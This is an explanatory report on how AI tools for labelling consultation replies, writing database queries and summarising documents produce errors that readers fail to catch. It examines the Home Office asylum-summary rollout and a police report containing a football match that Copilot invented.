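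The evaluation's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and *recall* (also called sensitivity) is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a reply, and the reviewer adds C, precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. Consult's average F1 was 0.76. F1 is a poor guide to whether the counts are right, because wrongly adding a theme to one reply and missing it in another both lower F1 but cancel out in the count. F1 also ignores the themes that Consult correctly left out, so nobody can calculate specificity from it.

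| Theme | Consult's count | Added by reviewers | Removed by reviewers | Count after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |

In Consult's count, A was the most common theme, but after the review, B was the most common by a wide margin. Error rates differ between themes, so even a comparison between two bars on the same chart can be wrong.

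Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the rankings negligible, because most themes moved by less than one place on average and the top three themes for this question stayed the same. But in four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On this question, a minister who asked for the most common view would have got the wrong answer. The reviewers' counts are also imperfect. In an earlier test, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of replies.

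Consult also often failed to identify replies that didn't fit the list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, but others marked views that the list had left out, and views without a theme don't appear on the chart.

### Did Consult agree with people better than they agreed with each other?

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator takes this as a sign that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

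That doesn't follow, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, and spent a median of 19 seconds on each response. When two people edit copies of the same draft, each version usually ends up closer to the draft than to the other version, even if the draft is poor. The two scores also come from different rounds, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the rounds. For replies that came through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers in the first round, then 0.86 against one reviewer in the second. The tool is unlikely to have improved that much by itself.

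In a fairer test, people label the replies without seeing the tool's answers. The Department for Transport did this for its own tool, CAT, which does the same job as Consult. CAT scored 0.75 against independent human labels and 0.93 against labels that reviewers produced by correcting CAT's. The two tests used different replies, so the reviewers' tendency to accept CAT's labels probably explains only part of the gap.

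In the independent test, CAT found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but only 71% of the themes it assigned matched theirs, so it tended to count too many. Consult seems to count too few, since reviewers of the benefits replies added almost three times as many themes as they removed. If a department switched from Consult to CAT, its counts for most themes could rise without any change in public opinion.

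### What officials did with the counts

The Scottish Government used its consultation to inform a planned bill on cosmetic procedures, according to *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, an announcement by DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. Humans checked every reply behind the AI tool's counts. The reviewers later said they would prefer to keep human checks but only for some replies.

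The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence and used the AI tool Consult to help identify themes. An evaluation on a sample of responses reassured the commission that the tool agreed well with people. The government announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

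The London Weekly's *AI breakthrough helps government work smarter and save millions* reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two human teams 83% of the time, while the teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult's test was easier because it could match either team.

The commission published its results as ranked percentages without a margin of error. For example, 361 people explained what they wanted from the water system after choosing "other" from a list of priorities. The top five themes were:

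1. Nationalisation (19%)
2. Safe and clean water (16%)
3. Climate resilience (11%)
4. Holistic water management (10%)
5. Regulation and accountability (9%)

If these are shares of the 361 replies, the last three themes are each only about four replies apart. Reviewers in Scotland changed the count for one theme by 68, though on a question with more replies, so the order of the last three themes means very little. The commission also had its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups, so it didn't rely on counts alone.

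### A query that runs and is wrong

Turning a question into a query doesn't involve labelling. The manager types a question, and the software passes it to a model along with a description of the database's tables and columns. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database runs it. A query that is valid but doesn't match the question still returns a number, without the error message that a misspelled column name would produce.

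Suppose she asks how many active customers the bank had between July and September.

| Error | What the query does | Effect on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong join | It combines the customer table with the account table and counts the rows. | A customer with three accounts counts three times. If staff open unwanted accounts, the bank seems to gain customers. |
| Wrong date range | It stops at "30 September", which the database reads as midnight at the start of that day. | Customers who were active only on the last day are missing. |
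| Wrong definition | It counts everyone with an open account as active, when the bank's managers mean people who made a payment. | The figure includes customers who stopped using the bank years ago. |

None of these numbers would look odd on a chart. The date error is especially hard to notice because it removes only one day in 92.

Some mistakes stay hidden until the data change. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a query that looked for the slowest lap in a motor race by sorting the times as text. It gave the right answer as long as every lap took under ten minutes, but it would miss an eleven-minute lap because "11:00" comes before "2:00" in alphabetical order. A dashboard that runs the same query every week could pass its tests at launch and return a wrong answer a year later.

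### Tests with wrong answers in the key

Researchers test these systems on sets of questions, each paired with a database and a reference query that should return the right answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the problems in *Spider 2.0* (2024), which come from real business databases. That model is two years old, so its score is weak evidence about today's systems. Newer scores are hard to interpret because many of the reference answers are wrong.

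Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to look for faults in the reference answers, and human experts checked everything it flagged. They found errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers from a version of Spider 2.0. Four of the Spider queries left out the last day of the period, and four counted rows more than once after a join. The BIRD query for a question about school grades 1 to 12 used enrolment figures that included kindergarten. People wrote these reference queries, so people also make errors like those in the bank example.

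Jin and Zhu counted ambiguous questions and formatting rules that the questions didn't mention, as well as wrong reference numbers, so the 62.8% doesn't mean that nearly two-thirds of the reference numbers were wrong. They used the answers as of August 2025, which Spider's maintainers revised that October.

The faults still strongly affected which system looked best. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and retested 16 open-source systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. A company that had picked the top system on the old list would have chosen badly. Even the best two got about one question in five wrong, though they come from a 2025 ranking and newer systems may do better.

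Correcting the reference answers can't settle every case. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many Spider tasks had several valid queries with different correct results. A count of "active customers" has the same problem until somebody at the bank writes down a definition. Until then, two managers who word the question differently may get different defensible figures, and each will see only their own.

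### Why a number hides its uncertainty

Counting removes doubt about individual cases because each one has to be recorded as a yes or a no, as the asylum claimant's guess about the police was. This happens before anyone writes the report, whereas an author has to delete words such as "I think" to hide doubt in a sentence. A reader of the total can't tell whether it includes ten borderline cases or a thousand.

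The Department for Transport hoped to estimate each label's uncertainty from the probabilities that the model computes. It expected lower probabilities for wrong labels, but the probabilities were close to 100% for every label the team tested, including those that reviewers rejected.

CAT therefore shows a range around each percentage. The software draws 1,000 random samples from the labelled replies and measures how much the percentage varies between them. The range reflects the uncertainty from having one set of replies rather than another, but it treats every label as correct. For the bank's 6.7%, the range would be about 6.2% to 7.2%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. With more messages, the range would narrow around the wrong number. Some CAT users asked whether they had to publish the ranges.

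The department's guidance on consultations recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over "47% of respondents felt", partly because people who reply to a consultation don't represent the public. But "dominant" could mean 47% or 80%, and an official can choose whichever word suits the policy. A number can be less misleading if staff have measured the labelling errors. The bank, for example, could report that about 2% of messages are complaints, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.1% if its estimate of specificity is wrong by up to one percentage point.

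## Do readers notice when an AI summary is wrong?

A bank that has measured its labelling errors can print a range beside its complaint figure. Most AI-written accounts carry no such warning, so readers have to notice mistakes themselves. In experiments, people who look at the source usually aren't misled by a wrong AI answer, but many people don't look, and they are almost as confident as those who do.

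### Missed alarms in a flight simulator

Long before chatbots existed, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied this problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They compared people flying a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse than those who relied on the instruments.

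Researchers in this field distinguish two mistakes. A person makes an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the computer didn't alert them to it, and an *error of commission* when they follow the computer's advice even though other information contradicts it. Both terms describe what the person does, not what the summary leaves out. A caseworker who overlooks the asylum claimant's 2023 arrest because the summary omits it makes an error of omission. If she copies "police arrested her" into the decision while the transcript on her other screen reads "I think they were police", she makes an error of commission.

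In a further experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system didn't flag). This is probably because people can compare wrong advice with the instruments, but a missing alert gives them nothing to compare. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Passing an AI summary to a colleague may therefore do little to catch errors if the colleague also reads only the summary.

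In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained such results by how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026), they reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military and concluded that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to do. Someone with several tasks spends less time on the one that a reliable machine is already monitoring. This is usually sensible, because a minister who reread every file behind a good summary would never finish. Skipping the check harms him only when the summary is wrong, but he doesn't know when that is.

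The machines in the early experiments were much simpler than a language model. A cockpit alarm, for example, doesn't explain its warnings. Bengio and colleagues extend the concern to current AI, and Okumura adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible.

### Wrong answers beside the right video

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave when the source is easy to reach. The study asked 917 people nine questions each, in three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Short videos on the same screen contained the answers. Some participants could also question an AI assistant that had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant answered accurately for two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third without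 warning.

The table shows the share of correct answers for the longer videos, which ran for one to five minutes.

| Help available | Participant watched the relevant passage | Participant did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and an accurate assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and an assistant giving wrong answers | 81% | about 20% |

People who had watched the passage mostly stuck to what they had seen. Among those who hadn't, people with an assistant that was wrong did much worse than people with no assistant. Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It was slightly lower among people who hadn't watched, but having a wrong assistant made almost no difference.

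The participants chose whether to watch, so those in the middle column were probably more careful to begin with. The gap between the columns therefore overstates how much watching alone would help a careless reader.

Participants checked the videos less when checking took longer. In the round with wrong answers, they skipped the relevant passage for about 45% of questions when the videos lasted under a minute and 60% when they were longer. A difference of a few minutes was enough to reduce checking, and an asylum transcript takes over an hour to review. Participants also relied on the assistant more as they got used to it. The share of answers for which they went straight to the assistant rose by 15 to 17 percentage points between the first round and the third.

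Relying on the assistant can be reasonable for someone who isn't going to watch the long video anyway. Based on the table, it raises their chance of a correct answer as long as the assistant is wrong less than 54% of the time. (With an error rate *e*, the expected score is 85% × (1 − *e*) + 20% × *e*, which exceeds 50% when *e* is below 0.54.) But having an assistant also makes people less likely to watch. Without one, participants watched the relevant passage before 75% of their answers. With one, they based 42% of their answers only on what the assistant told them. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which isn't true in work such as deciding asylum cases.

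These readers could reach the source and had the means to use it, but they had no reason to think they should do so at that moment.

### Checking hard and missing the fault

People who check the evidence can still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents, mostly by inspecting and testing the agents' output. Some never ran the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread their test results. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

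The study was small and concerned computer code, but the same thing can easily happen with a report. A caseworker could confirm that every claim in a summary appears in the transcript and sign it off in good conscience, without noticing that the summary omits the 2023 arrest. A manager could see from a record that an official opened the source and spent half an hour on it, but not whether the official's method could have caught the error.

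### A road sign that changed overnight

A caseworker who conducted the interview herself might notice an error in the summary, since she heard the woman describe both arrests. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether this kind of first-hand memory protects people from errors in a summary. Participants watched a 25-second animated clip of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, they read a summary that named the right sign or the wrong one, then had to pick the sign they had seen in the clip.

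Among people who read the accurate summary, 83.6% picked the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* describes this as a false memory implanted in more than half of the misled readers. That is too strong, because about 16% of the people with an accurate summary also chose the wrong sign. The difference between the groups, 39 percentage points, is a better measure of the summary's influence. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign and taken their answer from the text. In that case, the summary filled a gap in their memory rather than changing it, but a caseworker who relied on it in the same way would still put the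 mistake in her decision.

*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that the researchers planted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how readers react to mistakes that models make on their own. Those mistakes were often much larger. According to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*, 19 of the 20 summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote of the clips failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Anyone who had watched the clip would probably notice that the accident was missing, but a changed road sign is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

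Believing that AI wrote the summary did not significantly protect readers. TecnoAndroid reports that 46.3% of misled readers answered correctly when they believed a program had written the text, compared with 43.4% when they believed a human professional had. This suggests the effect has little to do with trust in machines. SmarterArticles traces it to experiments that Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published in 1978, which used slides of an accident at a junction and no AI. MIT Media Lab, which has run several experiments on AI and false memories, describes the capacity of AI systems to distort memory as "unprecedented". The road-sign results don't justify that word, although AI does make the summaries cheap to produce.

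In the 1978 experiments, misleading information also distorted people's memories more when they received it just before the test than immediately after the event. This is a problem for the caseworker, who reopens the file some weeks after the interview and may read the summary just before she writes the decision.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to office work. Its 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident, and the study tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it a day later. In *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team reports that errors distorted both memories and perceptions of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report protected people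 only partly.

One experiment found a weaker effect. NEWSru.co.il's *Диалоги с ИИ способствуют формированию ложных воспоминаний, внедряя в разговоры дезинформацию* describes a study in which 180 people read a news article and did a short unrelated task. Some then read an AI summary of the article, and others discussed it with a chatbot. People who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the groups given no misinformation, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and participants had read the original article only shortly before. The result is therefore weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless, though it supports somewhat better the conclusion that misleading conversations are worse.

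People also lose track of what came from AI. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people for *The AI Memory Gap* and found that those who had used AI were worse a week later at recalling which ideas it had supplied. This is another reason to doubt officials' own reports, such as those of the asylum caseworkers who felt that summaries had not influenced their decisions.

### Readers who say they distrust AI

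Readers can be sceptical of an AI summary and still be influenced by it more than they realise. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had both user reviews and an AI summary of them. They rated the summary as less helpful than the reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants said it was. Since they were already sceptical, they needed to be told that the summary had affected them rather than warned to be sceptical.

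Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read positive AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. A summary can cause such a shift by changing the emphasis, without inventing a fact that a reader could look up. However, the figures concern small consumer purchases, and a board would usually discuss an acquisition at greater length.

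Readers who are sceptical of AI-written text also need to be able to recognise it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. About half had to guess whether the abstract of a research paper was written by a person, written by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, when guessing at random would give 33%. Of the 33 abstracts written entirely by a model, they identified three and took 20 for purely human work. Some of their clues misled them. One participant concluded that an abstract was probably AI-written because it gave no results, but a person had written it.

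The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, and text from newer models would probably be harder to identify. But the participants judged single abstracts by strangers, whereas a director who has read the same finance chief's papers for six years might notice a change of style.

Labelling the abstracts had a mixed effect on trust, which Akpinar and colleagues measured on a scale from −2 to 2. They conclude that trust in all three kinds of abstract went from neutral to positive when readers knew how much AI was involved. But the estimated score for fully AI-written abstracts barely rose, from 0.51 to 0.54, while the score for human-written abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.78. The AI score crossed the threshold for statistical significance because of the uncertainty around it. Labels may therefore do more to reassure readers about human work than to make them wary of AI. The experiment measured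 trust, not accuracy, so it can't show whether a label helps readers find errors.

Readers might instead look for signs of doubt in the text. Okumura tested whether models include them, using six descriptions of a statistical link too weak to prove a cause. Four models released in 2026 warned against a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of their answers to academic requests, but in only 7% to 18% of their answers to requests for practical advice. The models usually restored the warning when asked to reconsider the causal relationships. But a manager would have to suspect a problem before asking, and he would see no sign of one in a confident answer.

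### Remembering more and knowing less

Someone who knows a subject well is more likely to notice when a summary has left something out, so it matters whether people who read AI answers build up that knowledge.

Melumad and Yun (2025) compared people who learned about a topic from ChatGPT with people who used ordinary web search. Monitor.hr's *Dobar je za brzinu, ne i za dubinu* reports that the ChatGPT users generally wrote shorter, more generic texts afterwards, with fewer facts, and that readers found these texts less useful. The ChatGPT users' knowledge was shallower even when both groups had the same information available. The researchers attribute this to passivity, because people using a search engine have to choose, read and interpret sources, while a chatbot does that for them.

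In two experiments reported in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), people who read AI-written summaries of historical events scored higher on factual questions than people who read expert-written blog posts or Wikipedia articles. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, also finds that AI-generated summaries had clearer learning benefits than other AI-generated material.

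The two findings are compatible, because recalling the facts in a text is easier than explaining a subject in one's own words. A good summary makes the main facts easy to see, so readers remember them. Searching is slower and less tidy, but it exposes people to disagreements and details that nobody selected for them. A summary may be the better preparation for a director who needs five figures for a meeting, but searching is likely to help her more if she has to judge whether those are the right figures.

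Karell and colleagues found this benefit even when the AI summaries were politically biased, so readers can learn a text's facts efficiently while absorbing a slanted selection of them.

### How many errors survive

A short calculation shows why occasional checking removes so few errors. Let *e* be the share of summaries with a serious error, *c* the share that readers check against the source, and *d* the chance that a check finds the error. If readers choose at random which summaries to check, and every error they miss misleads them, then

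Share of summaries that still mislead = e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose, with invented values, that *e* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *d* is 80%. Out of 1,000 summaries, 200 contain a serious error. Readers check 100 of the summaries, which contain 20 of the errors, and find 16. They miss the other 184 errors, so 18.4% of all summaries still mislead them.

| Change to the example | Summaries that still mislead |
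|---|---|
| None | 18.4% |
| Every check finds the error | 18.0% |
| Readers check half of the summaries | 12.0% |
| Readers check 10%, but choose summaries that are three times as likely as average to contain an error | 15.2% |

Readers open the source for only one summary in ten, so checking those summaries perfectly hardly helps. Choosing better which summaries to check helps more and takes no extra reading, but readers need some sign of which ones might be wrong.

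If a board receives ten summaries before a meeting and the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one misleads. Checking one summary in each pack is useful for that summary, but it lowers the chance for the whole pack only to 87%.

The calculation is pessimistic because it ignores that some readers already know the correct fact and that some errors would not change any decision. It may be too optimistic about checking, since someone who looks for the wrong thing will find far fewer than 80% of errors.

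### Pilots, radiologists and other careful readers

Some readers seem to check more often than others partly because they feel responsible. In a similar test, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance, as a signature box on an AI summary is meant to do for readers, had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to compare the automation with other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, so conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel responsible and to check.

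These pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. Experienced people know what normally accompanies a fault, and this knowledge can lead them to recall evidence they never saw.

Expertise seems to help, but not enough to rely on. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions from a decision-support system while they read mammograms. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, but the least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions.

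Readers also respond to some wrong answers without any prompting. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, the share of answers that participants checked against the video after asking the assistant rose from 7.9% with the accurate assistant to 15.7% with the wrong one for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer ones. The false answers evidently made a few people suspicious. The increase was larger for short videos, where a suspicious participant could check the answer in under a minute.

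Too much suspicion is also a problem. Akpinar and colleagues cite experiments in which readers rated identical texts far more positively when they were labeled as written by a human rather than by AI. A director who dismisses an accurate summary because a model wrote it may read nothing on the subject, and lose the kind of help that the accurate assistant gave people who skipped the videos.

None of these experiments tested directors, ministers or senior officials reading about their own organisations. Students flew the first simulator, and online crowd workers answered the video and road-sign questions. The professionals were pilots, radiologists and people with a background in machine learning. A director has more at stake than a crowd worker and may notice when a figure looks odd for her company. But she also reads under more pressure, and she rarely has the original evidence on the same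 screen in a form she can check quickly. Participants in the video experiment did, and could watch it in less than five minutes.

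## What happened when public bodies decided on AI-written material?

None of those experiments involved a real decision, but public bodies have made many with AI-written material in the file. The two best-documented cases are British. The Home Office has given all its asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises interviews, and a West Midlands Police report on public safety included a football match that never took place.

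### What the asylum pilot tested

The Home Office tried its summarising tool in two decision-making units in 2024, over two eight-week periods. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first period and 45 in the second, while 15 worked without it in each. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those using the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster, with summaries that had no page references.

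A technical specialist checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. The specialists judged 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office withdrew those summaries, and caseworkers handled the affected claims in the usual way.

Staff then checked the quality of a *dip sample*, a small selection of decisions that had already been made. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had neither helped nor harmed decision quality. But the caseworkers never received the summaries that the specialists had rejected. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with a complete human check, and it provides very little evidence about what caseworkers do with a bad summary.

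The dip sample had other weaknesses. The Home Office did not publish the number of decisions in it. None of the reasons reviewers gave for failing decisions concerned the tool, but reviewers might not have recognised an error the tool had caused. If a summary left out the fictional claimant's 2023 arrest and the caseworker then did not consider it, a reviewer would see only that the caseworker had overlooked it.

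The quality scores are also uncertain. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report to Parliament, found that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's own analysis for the same year gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. The pilot and the inspection both relied on records from the same scoring system, so a small effect of the tool could easily have gone unnoticed.

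The evidence on users' opinions comes from even fewer people. After the first period, 26 caseworkers answered a survey. About 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure that critics often repeat. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people. Only six caseworkers replied after the second period, and the Home Office left out their answers.

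The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small. It recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and evaluating the tool again on a larger scale.

### The rollout without the full check

On 20 April 2026 Norris, then the responsible minister, answered an MP's question about error rates by citing the 9% from the pilot. The tool went live a week later. Another MP had asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Norris pointed to the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and to regular quality checks on whether they have considered every document. The arrangements for evaluating the tool and collecting feedback were still "being set out". He didn't mention checking summaries before use, which had kept the faulty 9% away from caseworkers in the pilot. If the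 error rate hadn't changed, about one in eleven of the summaries caseworkers now received would be faulty.

Open Rights Group spent six months investigating the rollout, with the help of two MPs who put questions to ministers. In October 2026 it reported that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, that those checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had, and that the ministry had no plans for an independent audit. The group wants the tool suspended, so it has a motive to emphasise problems, but most of its evidence comes from the Home Office's own ministerial answers, letters and responses to freedom-of-information requests.

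Illingworth takes the numbers behind the error rate from one of those responses. The specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 are unexplained. A second reviewer checks summaries that fail or that someone flags, and 30 of the 56 that had a second review failed again. If only those 30 count as failures, the rate is 15%.

Both rates are well above 9%, but the specialists were not applying the same standard.

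| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a score of 2 or below for consistency |
| Treatment of a serious omission | Grounds for rejection | Lowers the score for relevance, which cannot fail a summary |
| Result | 9% rejected | 22% failed the first review |

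The live marking form has five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A specialist can give a summary the worst mark for relevance and still pass it if she finds it useful and consistent, so a summary without the 2023 arrest could pass. The live standard is more lenient in this respect, and the 22% may therefore understate the problem. But a live summary can also fail for being unhelpful even if every word is correct, and some of the 45 may have failed for that reason. The rise in the failure rate therefore doesn't show that the tool makes more than twice as many errors. The Home Office could clear this up by publishing all five scores for the 203 summaries.

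The 0.3% is also a rough estimate because, according to Illingworth, the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. He assumed one summary for each of the 17,515 cases that the Home Office handles in an average month, over four months. But the tool went live on 27 April, so it had run for only about three months by the end of July, which raises the share to nearly 0.4%. Some of those cases probably didn't need a new summary, which would raise it further. Still, the share would reach 1% only if the tool had produced as few as 20,000 summaries.

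A sample of 203 summaries can be large enough to estimate a failure rate if the specialists chose it at random. But checking that sample protects few claimants, because caseworkers still receive nearly all the summaries unchecked.

Caseworkers can report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries in that time and 9% were faulty, as in the pilot, caseworkers reported seven of 1,800 faulty summaries. Many may have noticed a mistake and found the right answer in the transcript without reporting it. Others may have noticed nothing, like many participants in the experiments.

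### The Home Office's defence

In late October the Home Office responded to a further report by Open Rights Group. The ministry stressed that trained specialists make the decisions and that AI only helps them process interview records and country information, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which relays a *Guardian* article. The ministry also said it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results.

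The first point depends on caseworkers reading the whole transcript, as the rules require. Some will, but others are likely to take shortcuts under pressure from their targets. When Tuckett's inspectorate surveyed caseworkers in the summer of 2025, 86% of the 252 who answered disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The compulsory monthly check covers whether caseworkers have considered the evidence. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that it doesn't cover the summaries.

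The second point will carry more weight once the results are out. The Home Office says there has been no independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration", though every asylum caseworker has them. It also confirmed to Parliament that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, as Open Rights Group reported in June, and noted that the tools had begun as pilots. The Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

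Claimants cannot help, because they "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims, Turley wrote. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported that an 84-page legal opinion concluded that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful, particularly where it doesn't inform applicants. Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, so it is one side's legal argument, not a ruling.

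### A document that did not exist

Tuckett's report appeared in June 2026, but his inspectors had finished their visits the previous October, and only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used the summarising tool. His findings therefore can't settle the argument about the rollout, and Open Rights Group have asked for a new inspection.

The inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT without permission in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office doesn't allow Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions. It introduced Copilot at about the same time as its approved search tool, and managers blamed the overlap for caseworkers' poor awareness of the approved tool. In the survey, 38 caseworkers (15%) reported using AI tools other than the two official ones in their interviews or decisions. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with the cases of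 misuse.

The UK Home Office refused a Moroccan woman's asylum claim on the basis of a document that did not exist, according to Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*. The woman said that she had fled with her child after forced marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. An immigration court relied on the same document when it rejected her first appeal. The mistake was discovered only in her second appeal, to a higher court, where the judge compared the use of such material to "relying on bogus evidence".

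The claim that AI invented the document is an inference. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the judge suggested only that the ministry may have relied on AI. The failure of the first appeal is worrying either way, because a court is supposed to test the evidence, and this one seems to have assumed that a document cited by a government department was real. But the refusal named the document, so somebody could eventually look for it. If an interview summary omits something, the claimant's lawyers have no such lead.

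### The match that Copilot invented

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which the city council runs, advises on the risks of large events. It advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to the visiting club's supporters, as West Midlands Police had recommended. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in a written report, which they delivered on 24 October.

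The country's chief inspector of police later examined the report and gave his preliminary findings in a January letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). The letter lists eight inaccuracies, most of them about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
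|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK in November 2023, against West Ham. | The match never took place. |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers. | Dutch commanders put the figure at 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army. | The police had merged several sources and presented the result as fact. |
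| Between 500 and 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose. | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities. |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags. | The Dutch police knew of one flag; official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags. |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers. | One official report mentioned a single assault on one driver. |
| They threw members of the public into the river. | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal. |
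| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries. | One officer suffered hearing loss. |

Cooke links only the West Ham match to AI. An interviewee from the force told his inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". It is the only item that anyone could disprove by checking a fixture list, and probably the least harmful, since it doesn't accuse the supporters of anything. The claim about the river is much worse because it presents a victim as an attacker.

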